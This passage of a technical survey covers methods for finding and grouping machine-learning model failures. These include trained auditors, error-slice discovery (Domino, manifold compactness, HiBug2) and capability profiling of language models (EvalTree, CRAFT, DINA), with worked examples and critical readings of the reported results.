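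where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts make the learner disagree with the references. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight succeed, or none does, every advantage is zero and the auditor learns nothing from the group. Training took 1,000 steps with 256 examples in each.

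Liu and colleagues told the auditor only to write a question that someone could answer from the picture, and did not mention difficulty. For comparison, they told an untrained copy of the auditor to write questions that are challenging for models like the one being tested. On PaliGemma2-3B, the untrained copy exposed an error in 21.4% of 20,000 attempts and the trained auditor in 91.1%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the right answers, and people settled the cases where those two disagreed.

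Liu and colleagues checked by hand 1,000 cases in which the learner and the references disagreed. The learner had really failed in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% nobody could have answered from the picture. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 91.1% of *all* attempts exposing an error, and the hand check is probably more reliable.

The auditor also gets no reward when the learner and the reference models make the same mistake, so training steers the auditor away from shared errors.

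Each test becomes a training example once it has a label, which can be the answer the reference models agreed on. For PaliGemma2-3B, Liu and colleagues generated one new example for every example in a task's existing training set, filtered the new examples, and trained the model on those that remained together with the originals. Accuracy on questions about science diagrams rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, just above the 84.6% of a model in the same family with nine times as many parameters. The comparison model trained only on the original data, so it had fewer examples.

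For Gemma3-4B they began with 1.3 million pictures. Copies of the auditor from several stages of its training wrote questions and altered pictures, and the learner trained on the combined set. They then trained a new auditor against the improved learner and repeated the process once. This time they included a control, which trained on the same pictures with questions from an untrained Gemma3-4B.

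| Benchmark | Before | Control | AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.8 for the MMBench result.) The gains over the control are large on every benchmark except POPE, but targeting may not explain all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues do not report where the control's answers came from. If the learner produced them itself, AuditDM's training data had better answers as well as better-targeted questions, and training on other models' answers can improve a small model without any diagnosis of its weaknesses. A control with random questions and the reference models' answers would separate the effect of targeting from the effect of better answers.

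In tests of the separate parts, the questions helped most. Newly generated pictures made the learner worse at diagrams because the image generator could not draw diagrams properly. Training the auditor and generating the data took 92 hours on 16 H100 chips, or 1,472 chip-hours, not counting the learner's fine-tuning.

### When the question is at fault

A wrong answer key can make a correct answer look like a failure, so a search for failures will also collect questions with wrong keys and then write more like them. As the learner improves, these questions make up a larger share of its apparent failures. People who checked AutoBencher's questions found errors in about 5% of the answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong key and the learner is always marked wrong on those. If it misses 40% of the other 95, 38 of its 43 apparent failures are real, but if it misses only 2%, about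 2 of 7 are.

*STELLAR* and similar methods rely on automatic judges, which can be wrong far more often than that. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether models keep to their documented behaviour when a request is reworded. The automatic judge flagged 312 possible failures, of which 19 remained after people checked them.

One safeguard is to take the answer from a source that the learner cannot see. AutoBencher's question writer works from Wikipedia articles or writes Python code that computes the answer. This makes the answers more reliable, but the questions can still be unclear. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks for a carbon isotope ratio "below normal", and the answer key says "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". A learner that gave the ratio itself would be marked wrong.

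Khairy and colleagues filter the questions before asking them. Each must be answerable from the transcript, be objective, seek information, sound like something a participant would ask, and not be speculative. Their judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the search's prediction of a failure cannot influence its verdict. On a separate test set, 85% of the answers it flagged were bad, and it caught 81% of the bad ones. But that set included many weak or deliberately corrupted answers. When nearly all the answers are good, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures.

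People usually make the last check, but they need to know the subject. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressives and conservatives to write acceptable political comments that a toxicity filter would wrongly flag. When participants wrote on behalf of the other side, raters from that side accepted their tests half as often as tests by their own members. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of AdaTest that lets the tester answer "Not sure" instead of having to choose pass or fail. Whatever the method, checking a random hundred of the flagged failures by hand takes little effort compared with training on them.

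| Test source | When to use it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | For a first look, or to compare models | Misses whatever its makers left out |
| Random sample of real use | To measure how often users meet a failure | Contains too few rare failures to recognise them |
| Search guided by a person (AdaTest, AdaVision) | To follow up a suspected weakness | Returns many variants of one failure |
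| Automatic search (AutoBencher, ProbeLLM) | To look for unknown weaknesses cheaply | Counts wrong or ambiguous questions as failures |
| Layer-by-layer search (FailureAtlas) | When inputs combine parts that someone can list | Repeats the judge's mistakes across thousands of prompts |
| Trained auditor (AuditDM) | To produce many tests and training examples for one learner | Misses errors that the reference models share |

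## Grouping failures into regions of the input space

A search like the ones above can find thousands of failures. Before collecting data to fix them, the developer has to sort them into groups and describe each group so that someone can find new examples of it.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often made mistakes on patients without one. A hospital that knows this can collect X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain. But hospital records may not note the drain, in which case someone has to discover the group from the images.

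Failures are easier to group when the data are in a table. Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, describe how to do this for a dataset of bank customers with a column for occupation. They calculate the error rate for each occupation among customers with the same correct label, and compare it with the average error rate for that label. This works only if the table has a column for whatever causes the errors.

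### The formal condition

Papers on images and tables call a failure region an *error slice*, and the task of finding one *error slice discovery*. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, set two requirements. One is that

average loss in the group > average loss overall + ε

where the loss measures how wrong the learner was on an example, and ε is a margin that the developer chooses. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is just the error rate. With an overall error rate of 15% and a margin of 20 points, a group needs an error rate above 35% to qualify.

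The group must also be *coherent*, meaning that a single idea a person can understand covers all its members. Without this requirement, the set of all wrong answers would qualify, with an error rate of 100%.

The developer should look for these groups in held-out data. Large models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there reveal little about how they will do on new inputs.

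### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, finds groups of similar failures and then looks for words to describe them.

1. **Embed.** Domino uses CLIP, which AdaVision also used, to turn each picture into an embedding that can be compared with the embeddings of phrases. For X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers trained similar models on the recordings and the doctors' reports that went with them.
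2. **Cluster.** Domino fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every example came from one of several hidden clusters and estimates what each cluster is like. Here a cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of right answers and a typical mix of predictions by the learner. Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the predictions differ most from the right answers.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, so that the description won't simply repeat the class name. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left. For one set of photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

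Ordinary clustering would put similar pictures together whether or not the learner got them right. To avoid this, Domino chooses its clusters to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its right answer, ŷᵢ is the learner's prediction, and j runs over the clusters. The exponent γ sets how much the answers and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose a picture fits two clusters equally well, except that the learner's prediction for it matches 90% of the predictions in the first cluster and 60% in the second. With γ = 1, the picture is 1.5 times as likely to belong to the first. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it is about 58 times as likely (1.5¹⁰). A high γ gives clusters full of errors that may have little else in common, while a low γ gives clusters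 of pictures that look alike but may contain few errors.

Domino builds on Spotlight, a 2021 method that looks for one region at a time. Spotlight fits a round patch over the embeddings where the average loss is highest. The patch has a minimum size (2% of the data in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests) so that it can't shrink to a handful of high-loss examples. Spotlight uses only the loss, so it can group false alarms with misses, while Domino tends to keep them apart.

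To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with at least one failure region they had planted. They did this by making one kind of example rare in training, correlating an irrelevant feature with the right answer, or corrupting some of the labels in one group. Domino found 36% of the planted regions, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the region correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of region.

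The 36% may slightly understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can have other weaknesses that nobody planted, and Domino got no credit for finding those. But on regions that came from an irrelevant feature, a much simpler method did better on photographs. It sorts the examples by right answer and prediction, and treats each combination as a group. If a bird detector has learned to rely on sky, most of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky, and a developer can see that without clustering.

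### Measuring coherence by counting neighbours

Domino has no direct measure of coherence. It relies on clustering to produce groups that make sense. Yu and colleagues propose a measure called *manifold compactness*. They link each picture to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, then count the links that stay inside the group:

manifold compactness = links inside the group / examples in the group

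A group of 100 pictures with 600 links between them scores 6. The name comes from the idea that embeddings lie on a curved surface, or manifold, which a chain of neighbours can follow.

The usual alternative is variance, which measures how spread out the pictures are using straight-line distance. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men had a higher variance (39.6) than all blond people (36.2), although the men are the more specific group. Compactness rose every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group this way.

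Their search gives every example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 if not. The first sum favours examples the learner got badly wrong, the second favours examples that are linked, and λ sets the balance. The weights may not add up to more than a fixed share of the dataset. To find another region, the developer removes the first one and runs the search again.

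Yu and colleagues tested the method on 886 public cases from the Domino project. The table shows the percentage of each returned group's top ten examples that belonged to the planted region. PlaneSpot is another clustering method.

| Method | Irrelevant feature | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
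| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

The new method's groups were also the most compact, but that is weak evidence because the method optimises compactness directly. A test on CelebA is more informative. A model trained to recognise blond hair was right on 76.4% of blond people. The new method found a group on which the model was right only 33.8% of the time, and all the pictures the researchers sampled from that group were of men. The model did about as badly on Domino's group, at 34.6%, but that group mixed men and women, which makes the pattern harder to see.

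However, a compact group still needs a name. Yu and colleagues looked at the pictures and described the groups themselves. For a set of toxic comments, they asked ChatGPT how ten comments from the group differed from ten others.

### Labelling first and grouping afterwards

Clusters sometimes have no sensible name. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as a description that an earlier method produced. HiBug2 avoids the problem by labelling the pictures before grouping them.

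1. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, such as whether the object is damaged or how sharp the image is. It gets some of its ideas by comparing pairs of pictures from the dataset.
2. The model tags every picture for every attribute.
3. A program lists the groups that share one tag, then two, then three, and drops any group with fewer than 10 pictures. This loses nothing, since adding a tag can only make a group smaller.
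4. The program keeps the groups that score at least 0.2 below the learner's average. It removes any that do better than a broader group containing them, because the extra tag doesn't help to explain the errors.

The whole search was about 510 times as fast for four-tag groups as checking every combination. Much of that came from building each group out of smaller ones. Dropping small groups and combining only the survivors made it about 7 times as fast as the same search without those steps. (Zeng and colleagues' capability trees sort a language model's test questions by the skills they need.)

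On pictures of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 failure regions for ResNet18, a small image classifier, and 499 for CLIP, each defined by three tags. One ResNet18 region was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the model confused with polar bears.

The 1,086 regions can't all be separate weaknesses. With 20 attributes, each picture belongs to 1,140 three-tag groups, so the same few mistakes can appear in hundreds of them. Some regions will also be due to chance, since a group can have as few as ten pictures.

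The regions were nevertheless useful for choosing data. Chen and colleagues added 500 pictures from the worst regions to ResNet18's training data, and its accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.839. Adding 500 random pictures instead raised it to 0.817, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on choosing pictures from the worst regions. For a model that finds cars and pedestrians, random pictures raised the score only from 0.651 to 0.655, while pictures from the worst regions raised it to 0.683.

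HiBug2 can only find regions that its attributes can describe. If nobody thought to tag chest drains, it would miss the problem with the X-rays, whereas a clustering method might still group those images together.

### Testing the methods on known blind spots

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created models whose weaknesses they knew completely. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained each model to detect whether a picture contained a square, but mislabeled the training pictures that had certain combinations of features. The models were almost never right on pictures with those combinations and were right about 99% of the time on the rest.

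They made 100 such models with one to three blind spots each. They considered a blind spot found if a method's groups together covered at least 80% of it, ignoring any group that was less than 80% inside it. In a second experiment, they planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in models trained on ordinary photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
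|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the learner's internal representation of each picture to two numbers, adds the learner's confidence and clusters the results. It came first in their tests and last in Yu and colleagues' tests, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers planted the weaknesses.

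The drop on photographs matters more. Even with looser thresholds, no method found half of the blind spots. Every method did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because it merged two or more into one group, and most methods did worse on narrow blind spots. Real models probably have many weaknesses, some of them narrow. Nobody can count the false groups from the photographs without a full list of each model's natural blind spots.

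### From a group of pictures to a description

A developer usually has to look at the returned pictures and decide what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get this right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures and asked them to describe where an object detector was weak. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot, or random selections of the detector's errors.

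The researchers then looked for up to 40 pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector did at least 20 points worse on those pictures than on a comparison sample of the same kind of object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching pictures to check.

People who saw Domino's groups were right 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

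Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. The three students who described each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

This is probably because the methods select pictures based on the learner's failures. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a learner that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method could return only the 10% it gets wrong, which would wrongly suggest that the learner is bad at zebras with people.

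An invented example shows the consequences of such a mistake. A bicycle detector is tested on 1,000 photographs of bicycles and misses 150, so it is right 85% of the time. Its real weakness is bicycles partly hidden by parked cars, of which it misses 90 out of 120. It also happened to be raining in 200 of the photographs, including 24 with a hidden bicycle.

A clustering method returns 20 pictures, 18 of them failures. All show a partly hidden bicycle in the rain, but people notice the wet streets and umbrellas, so the developer writes down "bicycles in the rain". The company then pays for 1,000 new photographs of bicycles in the rain. If these are like the old ones, 12% of them, or 120, will show a partly hidden bicycle. That is no more than 1,000 random photographs would have contained, whereas requesting partly hidden bicycles would have produced 1,000.

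### Measuring the whole group

The developer could have caught this by checking all 200 photographs taken in the rain. The detector misses 30 of them, or 15%, the same as its overall error rate. It misses 75% of all 120 partly hidden bicycles.

HiBug2 does this kind of check automatically because it tags the learner's successes as well as its failures. With a clustering method, someone has to go back and find every example that fits the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that automates that step for text, and cites Johnson and colleagues' finding as a reason to check the complete group.

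Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity filter wrongly flags comments about Muslims. The developer types "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into the question "Is the text related to muslim?" In one version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample comments. Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller and cheaper model, then uses those answers as examples and answers the question for every comment in the dataset. The developer then measures the filter's accuracy on all the comments that got a "yes".

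A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that use neither word. SemSlicer can select too broadly. For example, it selected a comment about Turkey under its governing party, which a developer might not count as a comment about Muslims. Reading a sample of the selected comments is a quick way to check for such errors.

Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer on 26 groups from four datasets that already had labels for group membership. The models under test did significantly worse than average on 7 of them. SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all 7, with one false alarm for a group of comments about gay people. The model's true accuracy on that group was 70.6%, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but its accuracy on SemSlicer's version was 63.8%.

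Sorting 6,000 comments for one group took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers. At that price, a developer can afford to check every description before collecting any data for it.

Seeing the whole group can also change what the developer is looking for. A researcher studying how well language models agree with people's moral judgements asked SemSlicer for texts about gender. Many of the results merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher realised they wanted texts about imbalances of power, and asked for those instead. The new groups took seven minutes to produce.

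## Profiling which capabilities a language model lacks

An image model often fails because of something visible in the picture, so grouping pictures by appearance can expose the problem. Grouping a language model's test questions by subject works less well. One question about trains may require only multiplication while another requires solving a pair of equations, and a question about mixing paint may also require solving a pair of equations. Several teams therefore sort questions by *capability*, what a model must be able to do to answer them. They aim to produce a *weakness profile*, a list, in words, of the capabilities on which the model scores low.

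### Building a capability tree

EvalTree, a method from Zeng and colleagues, arranges the questions of an existing benchmark in a tree. The top node holds every question, the nodes below it hold questions for increasingly narrow capabilities, and each bottom node holds a single question.

1. **Annotate.** GPT-4o mini reads each question with its reference solution and writes a phrase for the skill it needs. Its instructions forbid details from the question, so trains and paint should not appear in the phrase.
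2. **Embed.** EvalTree computes an embedding for each phrase.
3. **Cluster.** A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the questions into 2 groups, then 3, and so on up to 10. EvalTree keeps the division with the best *silhouette score*, which is high when groups are tight and far apart. It then divides each group in the same way, and stops when no division scores above zero.
4. **Describe.** Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini reads the phrases below each node and writes one phrase that covers them all.

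None of these steps uses the learner's answers, so a developer can build the tree once and use it to score any number of models. Like HiBug2's groups, each node also includes the questions the learner got right. But the phrases depend on GPT-4o mini's reading of one solution, and the learner may have tried a different method. Two of the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used, MMLU and CollegeMath, come with final answers but no worked solutions, so GPT-4o mini wrote those too, and some may be wrong.

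### Deciding which nodes are weak

The developer chooses a threshold τ, the accuracy below which a capability counts as weak. A node can score below τ by bad luck, so EvalTree applies a *binomial test*. If the learner got k of a node's n questions right, the test calculates how often a learner with a true accuracy of τ would get k or fewer:

p = Σ (n choose i) · τⁱ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

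The node passes as weak if p is below 0.05. With τ at 60%, some possible results are:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | p | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.01 | Yes |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.17 | No |
| 18 of 40 | 45% | 0.04 | Yes |
| 220 of 400 | 55% | 0.02 | Yes |

The node with 4 right out of 10 has a lower accuracy than the one with 18 out of 40, but a learner would have to get at least eight of the ten questions wrong before we could rule out luck.

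EvalTree puts a node in the profile only if the node passes the test and every node directly below it with at least 20 questions passes too. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 algebra questions correctly, with 32 out of 40 on basic operations and 18 out of 60 on abstract algebra. Algebra passes the test (p is about 0.03), but basic operations, at 80%, does not. EvalTree therefore leaves algebra out, moves down a level and reports abstract algebra.

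This rule can also hide a real weakness. For example, a node with 60 questions and 27 right answers has a p of about 0.01. If it divides into three children with 20 questions and 9 right answers each, every child has the same 45% accuracy as the parent, but a p of 0.13 because it has fewer questions. EvalTree rejects the children because they fail the test, and rejects the parent because its children failed. The profile then omits the weakness unless a smaller node further down passes. If the children had 19 questions each, they would have been exempt and EvalTree would have reported the parent.

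The tests can also produce false weaknesses, because EvalTree runs one at every node and does not correct for the number of tests. If 200 nodes had a true accuracy of exactly 60%, up to ten would pass the test by chance, though the rule about child nodes would remove some. Zeng and colleagues leave it to the developer to account for this when choosing τ. Lowering τ to 50% would help, since a capability with a true accuracy of 60% will rarely score significantly below 50%.

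I would trust the test less for chat requests that have no single right answer. For these, a judge model compares two models' answers twice, once in each order, and EvalTree counts the two verdicts as separate results. If the order never changes the verdict, 9 wins on 20 requests become 18 wins in 40 verdicts, and the p-value falls from 0.13 to 0.04 without any new evidence.

### Checking the profile

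Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. In TextDiff, GPT-4o reads 50 questions that the learner failed and 50 that it solved, then lists 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval has a language model list 20 capabilities for the whole benchmark and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then keep the capabilities with the lowest scores.

A useful profile should predict failures on new questions. To test this, Zeng and colleagues built profiles from 4,000 MATH problems and held out another 1,000. They used GPT-4o mini to match the held-out problems to the weaknesses in each profile. They tested two mathematics solvers this way, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DART-Math-Llama3-8B, and ran a similar test on 10,000 real chat requests. The questions matched to EvalTree's weaknesses had lower scores than those matched to other methods' weaknesses, whether the profile had to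 contain at least 1 weakness or at least 20. However, for each minimum size, the comparison used the setting of each method that gave the lowest score on the new questions, so these are best-case results.

The predictions also held on other benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues took problems from CollegeMath and placed each one in the MATH tree by following the closest cluster at every level. Accuracy on the problems placed in weak nodes was generally below τ.

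To measure how many weaknesses a profile misses, the researchers needed a model whose weaknesses they already knew. They wrote ten weaknesses for each of two benchmarks and simulated results for an imaginary model that did worse on the matching questions. They then scored each profile by its *F1*, which is high only if the profile covers most of the matching questions and few others. For example, a profile that covers 100 questions, including 60 of the 80 matching ones, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 0.67. At most profile sizes, EvalTree's F1 was higher than either rival's best F1 at any size.

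The last comparison used the profiles to generate training data. A language model wrote new problems, each aimed at a weakness drawn at random from the profile, and then answered them. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the mathematics problems and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on the programming problems. They tested the programming model on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks in Python. They also trained other copies of both models on the same number of problems, written either from the rival methods' profiles or from one general description of the subject. They repeated each training run with five random seeds.

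Training on EvalTree's problems produced the highest accuracy on both tests. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times the gain from the general description. A developer can't work out from this ratio how much the model improved, since gains of 1 and 0.4 points give the same ratio as gains of 10 and 4 points.

Twenty specific descriptions may also lead to more varied problems than one general description, which would help EvalTree even if its diagnosis were wrong. Variety is probably not the whole explanation, because the problems based on TextDiff and QualEval also had specific descriptions and helped less. A control that picked capabilities from the tree at random would have settled whether the diagnosis mattered.

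EvalTree was also the cheapest of the three methods. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, QualEval's language-model use cost about 8 times as much as EvalTree's, and TextDiff's cost about 20 times as much.

### Grouping criteria instead of questions

EvalTree scores whole answers, so a weak node doesn't show which part of the answers went wrong. CRAFT, the method of Gupta and colleagues, is meant to identify that part. It needs a benchmark with a *rubric* for every question, a list of criteria that a grader can mark separately. One criterion for a finance question might be that the answer uses the right line of the cash-flow statement when calculating a ratio.

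The finance questions have about 17 criteria each. Suppose a model meets 16 of the 17 on every question but never cites a source. It scores 94% on every question, so no group of questions looks weak, but it scores zero on the group of criteria about citing sources.

CRAFT works as follows.

1. A language model rewrites each criterion as a short description of the capability it tests. Finance and law together gave 20,443 descriptions.
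2. CRAFT clusters similar descriptions. A language model then writes broader labels and assigns every cluster to one of them, level by level. The top two levels come from the benchmark's own categories, and the finished tree has six.
3. The learner answers every question, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not. A node's score is the share of its criteria that the learner met.
4. CRAFT searches from the top for nodes with more than 30 criteria and a very low score, and relaxes the limit until it has enough. Once it picks a node, it rules out everything above and below that node on the same branch.

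A language model then writes 40 new prompts for each weak node, so a budget of 1,000 examples covers about 25 nodes.

CRAFT has no significance test, only the minimum of 30 criteria. If a learner's true rate of meeting a kind of criterion is 60%, its score on 31 of them has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and more if several come from the same answer. Choosing the lowest scores from a large tree therefore favours nodes that scored low by chance.

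### CRAFT, EvalTree and random data compared

Gupta and colleagues trained four small models on 1,000 examples chosen by CRAFT, by EvalTree or at random from the same subject. The same teacher model wrote the answers in every case. They tested the models on 13 other benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law. None of these benchmarks used the long-answer format of the diagnostic questions, so a model couldn't score higher simply by copying the style of those answers. The table shows the average scores.

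| Model | Subject | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

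CRAFT came first in seven of the eight rows. Its average advantage over random data was 3.1 points, but most of that came from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the other two models, it was never more than 1.4 points ahead. EvalTree beat random data in only five rows, and its average advantage across all eight was 0.7 points. Zeng and colleagues reported a much stronger result for EvalTree, their own method, but they used different subjects and mostly different models.

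Gupta and colleagues report a spread for every score, usually about one point or less for these averages, which they measured by running each trained model several times with random variation in its answers. They did not generate new data and train again, so the spread leaves out what is probably the larger source of variation. Their own results suggest this, since the same CRAFT procedure gave Qwen3-4B an average of 50.4 on law in a separate experiment, compared with 53.0 and a spread of 0.8 in the main results. A score of 50.4 would have put CRAFT behind EvalTree.

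The averages also hide large losses. CRAFT's data raised Qwen3-8B's finance average by a point over random data because the model got better at classifying short texts. It scored 82.1 on judging the sentiment of financial posts and headlines, against 71.8 with random data. But it did worse than with random data on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings (12.7 against 21.8), and on TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text (36.5 against 48.8).

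Gupta and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so their results show how the three ways of choosing data compare, but not whether any of them improved a model. They also didn't grade the trained models on the original kinds of criteria, which would have shown whether the diagnosed weaknesses had shrunk.

### How specific a weakness should be

A profile of a model's weaknesses should use categories narrower than "mathematics", which is too broad for a developer to act on, but broader than single problems, which would only repeat the list of wrong answers. The right level of detail depends on the model. A strong model may fail only on narrow tasks, such as applying tax-avoidance rules across borders, while a weak one may fail on legal obligations generally.

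Gupta and colleagues tested this by making CRAFT pick all its nodes from one level of the tree. The last column repeats the random-data scores from the main comparison.

| Model and subject | Second-finest level | Finest level | Varying level | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 43.6 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 42.3 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, law | 47.8 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
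| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 43.6 | 40.1 | 50.3 | 46.9 |

Letting the level vary worked best in every row, and neither fixed level was consistently better. In law, all four fixed-level results were below those for random data, so targeting weaknesses at the wrong level may be worse than using randomly chosen data. The differences for Qwen3-4B are small enough to be noise, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.3 and 6.8 points lower than it did with random data.

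### Inferring skills from a pattern of answers

EvalTree puts each question in one place in the tree, but a question can need several skills at once. If the learner gets it wrong, the developer can't tell from that question alone which skill was missing. Teachers have the same problem with students, and educational researchers have developed statistical methods for it, called *cognitive diagnosis*.

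Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, applied one of these methods to language models. It is called DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". A language model first fills in a table, the *Q-matrix*, which records the skills that each question needs. DINA then assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and that

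- a learner with every skill a question needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s;
- a learner who lacks any of them answers correctly with probability g.

The *slip rate* s allows for careless mistakes and the *guess rate* g for lucky answers. Luo and colleagues set both to 0.1.

Suppose a model correctly answers a question that needs only arithmetic, then gets two questions wrong that need both arithmetic and geometry. If the model initially has a 50% chance of having each skill, it is equally likely to have both skills, only arithmetic, only geometry, or neither. The likelihood of each case is the product of the probabilities of the three results in that case. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all four, 0.9, gives the probability of that case after seeing the answers.

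| Has arithmetic | Has geometry | Likelihood of the answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 81% |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |

Under DINA, the model has an 82% probability of having mastered arithmetic and a 10% probability of having mastered geometry. Counting correct answers would have misleadingly suggested that the model was weak at arithmetic, because it got only one of its three arithmetic questions right. DINA attributes the errors mostly to geometry, which the one question the model solved did not require.

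Researchers can estimate slip and guess rates in a school from the answers of many students. Luo and colleagues had only one model to diagnose, so they had to fix the rates in advance. A guess rate of 0.1 would be too low for a four-option test, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

A more serious problem is that DINA can't represent a half-learned skill. If every question needs a single skill, and the learner gets c of n right, the odds that it has the skill are 9^(2c − n) to 1. The probability that it has the skill is therefore 99.98% if it gets 52 out of 100 right, but 0.02% if it gets 48 right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are a rough guide for generating data and not calibrated measurements.

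This matters for one of their main findings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on model-generated examples and used DINA to assess its skills before and after. Skills that were already strong, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra, got worse. They call this a "polarization of competence". The effect may be real, but DINA would exaggerate any small change in accuracy that crossed the halfway point.

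### Training on the skills that DINA finds weak

KITE, Luo and colleagues' training method, uses the DINA profile to resist this decline. In each of five rounds, the learner writes 2,000 new questions aimed at its weak skills. KITE makes unlikely words more probable during writing to make the questions less predictable. The learner then answers each question ten times, and KITE keeps 500 questions from the middle range of agreement between answers, which should be hard for the learner but not impossible. GPT-5 mini checks and corrects the answers before training.

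Luo and colleagues tested five small models on four reasoning benchmarks, averaging over three seeds. KITE scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than training on the original human examples alone. An earlier method, CDS, also writes questions from a cognitive diagnosis but doesn't filter them by agreement. It scored within 0.2 points of training on the human examples, and 0.3 to 0.9 points above Self-Instruct, which generates questions without any diagnosis. In this comparison, diagnosis made the generated questions more useful, but they were worth adding to the human examples only if a further step selected the best ones.

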